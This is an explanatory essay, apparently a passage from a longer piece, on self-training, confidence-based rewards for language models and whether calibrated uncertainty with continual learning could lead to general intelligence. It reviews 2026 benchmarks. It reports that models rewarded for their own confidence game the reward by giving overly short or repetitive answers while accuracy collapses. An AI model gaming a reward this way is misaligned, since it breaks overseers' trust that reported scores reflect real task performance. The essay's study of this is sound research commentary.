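The confidence threshold limits errors only if the classifier's confidence is calibrated on the unlabelled inputs it accepts. Suppose it accepts 1,000 pseudo-labels with 95% confidence. At 95% accuracy, 50 would be wrong, but if the real accuracy is 70%, 300 are wrong. Such a gap is realistic, since Mixtral's confident answers about social media posts were less than 70% accurate in Schmaltz's tests.

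Retraining then makes the classifier more confident in the 300 errors, because the training loss treats them like the 700 correct labels. If confidence rises to 0.99 on all 1,000 while accuracy stays at 70%, the classifier's overconfidence grows from 25 to 29 percentage points, and all 300 errors pass the threshold in the next round.

Accuracy can change from 70%. If the wrong pseudo-labels are scattered among similar inputs with correct ones, the correct labels may outweigh them and the classifier may improve. If the errors share a cause, such as a new scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy, they reinforce one another. Dataset shift tends to produce errors that share a cause.

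Test-time entropy minimisation does something similar without fixed labels. When a batch of new inputs arrives, the system computes the average entropy of its predictions. It then slightly changes some of the network's weights, often only those that rescale values between layers, to lower that average, and uses the updated network to give its answers.

With two classes, let d be the gap between the logits and p the probability of the first class. The slope of the entropy H (in natural units) is

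dH/dd = −d · p(1 − p).

The slope always has the opposite sign to d, so a step that lowers the entropy widens the gap, whichever class is ahead. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so the step moves a 0.6 probability of pneumonia towards 0.7 even when the X-ray shows healthy lungs.

The network's answer for one input can still change because all inputs share the same weights. As the network becomes more confident about many similar X-rays, its diagnosis of an uncertain one may change. But the average entropy would also be zero if the network gave every X-ray the same diagnosis with complete certainty. Lowering the entropy makes the network more confident, so its calibration gets worse unless its accuracy rises enough to match.

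### Confidence as a reward

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same ideas to language models through reinforcement learning. Training for mathematics ordinarily rewards a model when its final answer matches a known one. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) instead has the model answer each question many times, and gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise.

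Other methods reward confidence directly. One, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, averaged over the answer. Others reward low entropy or a high probability for the whole answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces these rewards to pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation, and compares five of them on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without fine-tuning.

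The researchers trained the model on DAPO-17k, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on the majority vote matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. He and colleagues varied four training settings across the five methods, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. With the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

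The methods failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty declined slowly and did not collapse during the first pass. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made the answers too short, because each additional token lowers that probability. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, and the model lowered the average by repeating predictable text.

For majority voting, He and colleagues work out what the reward does to a single question. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best new value under this objective is

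p* = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). With β = 1 and a starting probability of 40%, three full rounds would raise the probability to 64%, 83% and then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way each time. He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that each update makes it more likely. Strictly, the increases must also not shrink too fast, or the probability could level off below 1. As with the entropy slope, the derivation does not depend on whether the answer is right.

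To check this, they used an entropy reward to train the model separately on each of 25 problems. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### Why accuracy rises before it falls

He and colleagues call this process sharpening, and it can raise accuracy without adding any knowledge. Suppose a model faces 100 problems. On 60 of them it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 40 it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Complete sharpening would have these effects:

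| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of a single answer | 48% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 60% | 60% |
| Average share of votes for the majority answer | 56% | 100% |

After training, a single answer is as accurate as a majority vote was before, and it takes less compute to produce. But on the 40 difficult problems, the chance that ten answers include a correct one fell from 97% to zero.

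The damage to the uncertainty signal is worse. Before training, the vote share was close to the accuracy on average, and a threshold of 0.55 perfectly separated right majority answers from wrong ones. After training, the vote share is 100% everywhere, so the model is overconfident by 40 points and its confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A system that learns this way loses the signal it would need to ask for help. The example is idealised, but He and colleagues also saw entropy fall faster when the reward was based on majority answers than when it was based on correct answers, and confidence grew in wrong answers as well as right ones.

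Sharpening alone does not explain the later fall, since accuracy in the example levels off at 60%. Accuracy probably falls because training on one problem changes the weights used for all the others, which can change the majority answers. A habit that makes every vote more unanimous, such as giving the same simple answer to many problems, would earn a high reward and spread. The short and repetitive answers show that such habits do emerge with other rewards.

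Shared weights can also help. He and colleagues trained the model, one problem at a time, on six problems for which the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong. As a result, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. However, training directly on those two problems had also corrected the answers, so they were unusually easy to correct.

The paper recommends using these rewards on small sets of problems, where training changed the model only locally and did not cause collapse. It also proposes using the number of steps before collapse as a quick test of how well a model's initial confidence matches its correctness. Models that take longer to collapse gain more from later training with correct answers. Both proposals use confidence within the range where it is already reliable and do not extend that range.

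### Checks from outside the model

The simplest remedy for bad pseudo-labels is to have a person check a random sample. In a sample of 100 from the 1,000 labels above, they would find about 30 errors instead of the expected five, which is more than enough reason to stop the process before retraining.

Another remedy is to reward calibration as well as correctness. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, which does this by having the model give a confidence q with each answer. One way to score q is to subtract from the reward the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answers are right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.27 for a stated confidence of 0.95 and 0.21 for 0.7, so stating the true accuracy earns the highest reward. But calculating this reward requires the correct answers. If a majority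 vote replaced them and the model matched it 95% of the time, the best confidence to state would be 0.95, however often the vote was wrong.

Computers can check the answers to some tasks. Finding a formula for an integral is hard, but a program can test a proposed formula at a few points. Computers can also run code and verify formal proofs. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses such checks to train a model that generates its own coding tasks, chosen for how much it can learn from them, and then solves them. He et al. argue that these checks are more promising in the long run, because a compiler doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. In their early experiments, a reward based on verification kept improving the model without the collapse they saw elsewhere.

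In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, Absolute Zero's outside checks did not lead to higher mathematics scores straight away. After 45 steps, R-Zero scored 1.0 to 3.5 points higher for all four models. However, R-Zero trained on mathematics while Absolute Zero trained on coding, and 45 steps may be too few for the advantage of reliable checks to appear. Most questions a radiologist faces have no such check, and a program that passes its tests can still be wrong in cases they don't cover.

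A model can learn useful prediction skills from data with no connection to the real world. Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) describes work at Tel Aviv University and Stanford in which one model generated sequences of symbols and another learned to predict them. The first model gradually produced better exercises, and the second improved at predicting text, images, music and DNA. The researchers stress that the method can't teach a model facts about the real world.

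In November 2026, Induction Labs reported a model that chose its own experience. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), David Li's "intrinsic discovery" method reached up to five times more diverse states while exploring a computer terminal. A terminal world model trained on this experience beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out benchmark. Such a model predicts exactly what a terminal will display after a user's keystrokes, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) explains for a similar system.

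That stage of training used no human-supervised data, but it did have outside checks. A working terminal returns the true result of every command, much as the physical world does for a robot, and the benchmark provided a separate test. Greater diversity could come from rewarding novelty, prediction error or disagreement between models, so the result is not specific evidence for using epistemic uncertainty as a guide. A terminal is also an easy place to explore, because its output is mostly predictable and a fresh copy can replace one the model has broken.

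## The argument that this leads to general intelligence

The argument that self-learning systems lead to general intelligence has five premises:

1. General intelligence requires learning after deployment.
2. To learn after deployment, a system has to notice where its knowledge ends.
3. Calibrated uncertainty tells the system where that is.
4. A system that has noticed a gap can find the correct answer and learn it without damaging what it already knows.
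5. Repeating this process produces general competence.

People draw conclusions of three different strengths from these premises. The strongest is that calibrated uncertainty, in a system that acts on it, is sufficient for general intelligence. A weaker conclusion is that it is necessary, and the weakest is that it helps.

Each conclusion depends on different premises. Sufficiency depends on the last three, because they describe what the process would achieve, and it would hold even if other kinds of system could also become generally intelligent. Necessity depends on the first three, and the third must be strengthened to the claim that only calibrated uncertainty can reveal the gaps, because otherwise a system could use something else. Usefulness requires only that the warnings are right often enough to be worth the resources they use.

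### Who claims what

The best-known versions of the argument are more modest than the full one. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the open-world learning loop with the hotel robot, believe the next generation of AI agents will need such a framework. They expect it to make an agent more knowledgeable and powerful over time, but describe its goal as less ambitious than imitating human learning in robots. Their loop starts when the agent detects something new, and this detection doesn't require a calibrated probability.

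In *Scalable Uncertainty* (2024), a keynote at the International Symposium on Mathematical Programming, Van Roy of Stanford University argued that AI needs to know what it doesn't know. The talk's abstract says this knowledge is essential for gathering informative feedback that can improve AI further. Van Roy acknowledged that large models currently lack this knowledge and said that how to design networks that could supply it is an open problem.

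Schmaltz, whose estimator rejects a language model's doubtful answers, connects uncertainty to general intelligence most directly. Schmaltz defines controllable general intelligence as this same behaviour over arbitrary tasks and types of input, with the number of rejections approaching zero. Since a rejection can prompt the system to search for more information or reformulate the problem, Schmaltz thinks a reliable estimator would effectively resolve the main technical limitations of language models.

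Better uncertainty estimates can reduce rejections only so far unless the model also improves. In Schmaltz's tests, Phi-3.5 answered about three-quarters of the social media posts correctly. If at least 95% of the accepted answers must be right, even a perfect estimator could accept no more than 0.75/0.95 = 79% of its answers. Schmaltz's estimator accepted under 2%. Better uncertainty estimates could raise that share towards 79%, but handling the remaining 21% would require a better model or help from outside it.

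Other writers, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, argue that general intelligence requires learning after deployment, but they don't rely on calibrated uncertainty. Their arguments support only the first premise.

### Does general intelligence require learning after deployment?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, describes a learning step as

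(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ),

where θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the system stores outside them, such as notes or reusable programs, and e is its experience. The update rule U can change the weights, the stored state or both. A chatbot that saves a note about a user's job has learned something in this sense, although its weights stay the same.

If notes count as learning, the premise is hard to dispute, because no system can know in advance what a particular employer wants. Some definitions of general intelligence also include it. Henning's *Continual Learning* discusses one by Hendrycks and colleagues that uses the abilities human intelligence tests measure. These include storing long-term memories, on which AI models scored close to zero. Henning adds that memory isn't enough. A home robot needs to remember which plants it watered last week, but it also has to generalize from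 such experiences and adapt when conditions change.

The main dispute is whether the weights have to change. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton and Javed argue that they do. The two have founded a company to build continually learning agents. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet.

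Patel gives a more practical argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. AI companies train models on millions of tasks that a computer can check and that the model can attempt thousands of times in parallel. Nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company, so a model has to learn the skills these require from a small amount of real experience.

A model can learn from a small amount of experience by keeping it in its context, the input it is currently processing, but this uses a lot of memory. Patel calculates that the language model Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much as its weights hold per token of training text. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a video record of six months at work, or roughly 1,000 hours, would need about a billion tokens and 320 terabytes. A written record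 would need far less, and newer designs compress the context, so the memory requirement is an obstacle but doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

Patel describes the opposing bet as the idea that broad enough training will produce a general problem solver that learns whatever it needs within its context. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, thinks that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Others at AI companies expect continual learning to matter but think it is close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was some evidence continual learning is less difficult than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

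Systems can be very capable without updating their weights in use. In September 2026, leaderboards run by the company Snorkel AI showed Claude Opus 5.5 passing 38% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test based on long professional workflows. Claude Opus 5 completed 44% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0, where agents operate a computer. However, these results don't show that a system with fixed weights can become fully general.

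A more direct test is whether agents can make good use of a long history. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave three models up to 40 coding tasks in a single session and compared their success with that of fresh copies on the same tasks. With a 200,000-token context and summaries of older material, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as the fresh copies, while DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse. Expanding the context to a million tokens, which kept far more of the original history, hurt all three. Their success rates were then lower than those of the fresh copies by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek.

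This counts against the idea that longer contexts alone will solve the problem. But Froger and colleagues also found evidence for the companies' broader bet. They trained a smaller model on sequences of personal assistant tasks, with history carried over from one task to the next, and then tested it on coding. It did 6.0 points worse in a long session than in fresh ones, while a copy trained on the same kind of task one at a time did 21.9 points worse. Training before deployment can therefore improve a model's ability to use experience, even for a kind of work the training didn't include.

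These accounts don't credit a detector of dataset shift with the progress. Patel attributes it to training on checkable tasks, and Froger and colleagues attribute their improvement to training on sequences. The code-completion model Cursor Tab, a commercial system that does update its weights, learns from which suggestions users accept. Companies may use detectors they haven't described.

Google's Titans design comes closest to the mechanism in the argument. According to Transformer, it places a small memory module next to a frozen main model, and the module changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens. But surprise measures how badly a prediction failed, so it is available only once the outcome is known, and random noise would also produce it.

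### Does a system have to notice where its knowledge ends?

A system that learns from every outcome doesn't first have to notice that it is ignorant. A simple learning rule changes a weight w by

α(y − ŷ)x,

where x is the input, ŷ the prediction, y the outcome and α the step size. Suppose x is 1 and α is 0.1. If the system predicts 7 and the outcome is 10, the weight rises by 0.3. If it predicts 10, the weight stays the same. The outcome determines how much the system learns, and its confidence plays no part. This fits Sutton's view that an agent should always be learning, rather than switching learning on when it meets something new.

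Outside checks, such as proof checkers and program tests, can also reveal gaps that a model's uncertainty estimates miss. In one of the sessions that Froger and colleagues studied, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The agent kept the script and reused it in later tasks without checking the limit. Across 1,574 runs, agents using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for agents using scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. The scripts with this check may also have come from easier tasks, so the check may not explain the whole difference. Still, the check only compares the records retrieved with the records available, so it requires no estimate of uncertainty.

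Defenders of the premise can reply that such checks come after an attempt, and some attempts are too expensive or dangerous to make. A lawyer can't lose a case a thousand times to learn how to win it. An agent whose mistakes are irreversible needs the warning before it acts, as in Plaut and colleagues' work on asking for help. Self-knowledge also matters when feedback is scarce and the system has to choose what to ask about, which is Van Roy's point about informative feedback.

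The premise therefore holds for some kinds of learning and not for others. It is weakest in programming and mathematics, where a system can make many attempts easily and computers can check the results, and strongest in medicine, business and other work where feedback is slow, expensive or incomplete. General intelligence would have to include both kinds of learning, so outside feedback doesn't refute the premise, but it removes much of the need for self-knowledge in the areas where AI has been easiest to train.

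### Can the system get a warning, find the answer and keep what it knows?

Calibration is the weakest part of the argument as stated, because a model can be perfectly calibrated on familiar inputs and still fail to detect unfamiliar ones. Other detection scores can fail too if, as Li and colleagues argue, the classifier never learned the features needed to detect them.

The argument is much easier to defend if it requires only a useful warning instead of calibrated uncertainty. Detectors work well on many inputs far from the training distribution, and broad pretraining generally improves them. The system also doesn't have to notice every gap in its knowledge immediately if it will meet similar inputs again. But the argument then relies on imperfect detectors, and whether their mistakes matter depends on how the system learns.

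Noticing a gap also doesn't supply the answer, and models rewarded for their own confidence or majority answers eventually got worse. People, experiments and programs can provide better answers, though each covers only some questions. In Patel's proposal, a user gives the model a thumbs up or thumbs down at the end of a week's work. If the user approves, the original model is trained to make the predictions it would have made with the whole week in its context. The proposal doesn't use an uncertainty estimate to decide when to learn, and if the user approves a mistake, the model may learn that too.

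The remaining problem is learning without forgetting, and Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In the proposed cure, each weight has its own step size, which the system learns. If a weight that matters for old skills has a step size of 0.0001 and a spare one has 0.1, the same error signal changes the first a thousand times less. The system also keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety a network starts with. According to Sequoia Capital's interview, this is a research plan for the next couple of years. Javed doesn't think engineers could just apply the method to an existing language model, because a model has to learn its step sizes from the start of training.

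Bing Liu, of the hotel robot work, is more cautious about Google's Nested Learning, which combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly so that new information does less damage to old knowledge. Liu told the publication Transformer that it probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Liu thinks human-level learning would also require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve. Google's tests did not cover learning new skills in real-world settings, and the models had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

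The computer scientist Yejin Choi, also quoted by Transformer, points out that safety tests done before deployment may no longer be valid once a model has changed itself. This could be a problem even when an update succeeds.

### Does repetition lead to general competence?

Suppose a system has 100 gaps in its knowledge, and in each round it fills every gap its detector finds. If the detector has an independent 60% chance of finding each remaining gap in every round, about 40 gaps will remain after one round, 16 after two and one after five. But if the detector finds 60 gaps in the first round and misses the same 40 every time, those 40 will remain however many rounds the system runs.

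The failures described by Li and colleagues are of the second kind, because showing the same dog to the same three-class network again won't produce new features. But learning can change the features, so a system that learns about foxes might also acquire the features it needs to notice that dogs are unfamiliar. Whether repetition leads to general competence depends on whether each round of learning exposes more gaps than it hides. No one has measured this over enough rounds to know, but several benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents improve with experience at all.

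#### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sequences of related problems. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries as it goes. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes the format of columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other five sequences involve a codebase, radio signals, studies of disease, sales forecasts and poker.

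A strong model could score well on such problems without learning anything. To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The gain is the difference in reward. To compare sequences with different scales, they divide it by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (r_exp − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh),

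where r_exp is the mean reward with experience, r_fresh the mean reward without it and r_max the highest possible mean reward. If a system earns 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalized gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25%.

The normalized reward uses the same formula but replaces each system's fresh score with GPT-5.4's, so it reflects ability as well as learning. The table shows averages for systems based on two of the models. "Full history" keeps everything in the context, "notepad" lets the model write notes for itself, and Mem0 and ACE are dedicated memory systems.

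| Model | Memory | Normalized gain | Normalized reward | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
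| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |

Every system in the table learned something, but the best captured only a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. It does in most of these comparisons, but Mem0 matched the kept history on gain, and many of the margins of error overlap.

The pattern of the gains matters more for the argument than their size. The best system improved clearly at forecasting sales and mapping radio signals, but hardly at all on the codebase, the disease studies or poker. Asawa and colleagues also looked at the first problem after each change in the environment, when a system must apply old knowledge without any feedback on the new conditions. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain on these problems. Most of their improvement seems to have come from practice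 under the same conditions, which is far from the kind of learning that would produce general competence.

The benchmark also offers some evidence that uncertainty would help. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. A system that detected that the database had changed, and lowered its confidence in what it remembered, should do better. But none of the systems tested was built around such a signal, so the results don't show how much it would help.

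These results come from models that are no longer the newest. Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, covers 12 systems and 301 problems, and Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still at the top in September 2026. The original comparison also left out systems that learn by changing their weights, the kind of learning Patel and Sutton consider most important.

#### When earlier tasks help with later ones

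Experience is more useful when later tasks reuse parts of earlier ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two kinds of task sequence for coding, research and reasoning. In the first, a later task needs a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a procedure from an earlier one. The second is an ordinary stream of tasks, with no guarantee that anything will be reusable. The benchmark measures how much an agent gains from earlier tasks, including on tasks held back until the end.

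On the sequences with reusable parts, memory designs differed clearly in how well they helped agents learn from new experience. On ordinary streams and held-back tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agents worse. Shu and colleagues also built a memory system, MemProbe, that filters out unreliable experiences before storing them. This is close to what the argument needs, because a system that can't tell good lessons from bad ones will accumulate both. But they conclude that agents still need better memory designs, which balance learning new things with reliably reusing old ones.

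The contrast between the two kinds of sequence is a problem for the fifth premise. A benchmark designer can make sure that each task prepares an agent for the next, but tasks outside a benchmark may not come in such a helpful order. A defender of the premise could answer that people face the same difficulty and still become competent at many things. People do so partly by choosing what to learn next, while the agents in these tests had to take the tasks in a fixed order.

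#### Faster without being better

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that experience can make agents faster without making their final work better. Five agents built machine-learning models for a series of related problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its history and files, and the other started afresh on each problem. A quarter of the way through the time, the experienced agents' best solutions were ahead by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five experienced agents were still ahead.

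This result is ambiguous for the argument. Reaching a good solution sooner leaves more time for other problems, so the time saved could add up over a longer series. But if experience doesn't raise the level an agent finally reaches, repetition won't enable it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Thirty minutes may also be enough for a fresh agent to rediscover most of what the experienced one remembered, in which case experience would help more on harder problems.

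The tasks in the *Continual Learning Exam* come from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Later levels build on earlier work. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after a failure. Across 17 systems, the median benefit of the feedback and second attempt was 5.3 percentage points.

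Those scores don't show how much the agents learned. A system that learned nothing and had a fixed 75% chance of passing each level would pass 46% of the levels and complete 24% of the tasks, almost exactly what the best system did. If later levels are harder, a constant success rate could be a sign of learning, but only a comparison with a fresh copy of the system, as in Continual Learning Bench, could show that.

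The exam's designers also rank learning systems in five tiers by how much the systems decide for themselves. At the first and lowest tier, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and how. At the third, the agent can adapt how it learns to unfamiliar fields without new help from its own designers. At the fifth, it chooses its own research problems. The exam's designers place current agents at the first tier, with signs of the second. A process that leads to general competence would have to reach at least the third.

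### Where the disagreement lies

The public debate about continual learning is mostly about the first premise, and resolving it would not settle the rest of the argument. Calibrated uncertainty could turn out to be unimportant even if Patel and Sutton are right that weights have to change, because the methods they propose learn from users' reactions and observed outcomes. If scaling is enough, as Lambert argues, a system that never updates its weights might still need good uncertainty estimates to decide when to look something up.

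Calibrated uncertainty is necessary only if nothing else can serve the same purpose, and tests, users and prediction errors already serve part of that purpose. The argument for necessity is stronger when a system must recognize its ignorance before acting, but even then the system needs a useful warning, which need not be calibrated.

Sufficiency is much harder to defend, because the warning, the correct answer and the safe update must all work on problems far from anything the system has learned. The main dispute is over the third and fourth premises, since repetition cannot close a gap that the system never notices or fills with a wrong answer. The evidence on the fifth is too short-term to show whether gains would keep accumulating if those two problems were solved.

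The weakest claim, that uncertainty helps, would be the easiest to test. Researchers could give two copies of an agent the same sequence of tasks and let only one use its uncertainty to decide when to check an old belief, ask for help or learn something new. The difference in their gains would show how much the signal contributes. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a benchmark, ImprintBench, that already tests whether systems recognize gaps in their own knowledge, absorb new facts and correct outdated ones.
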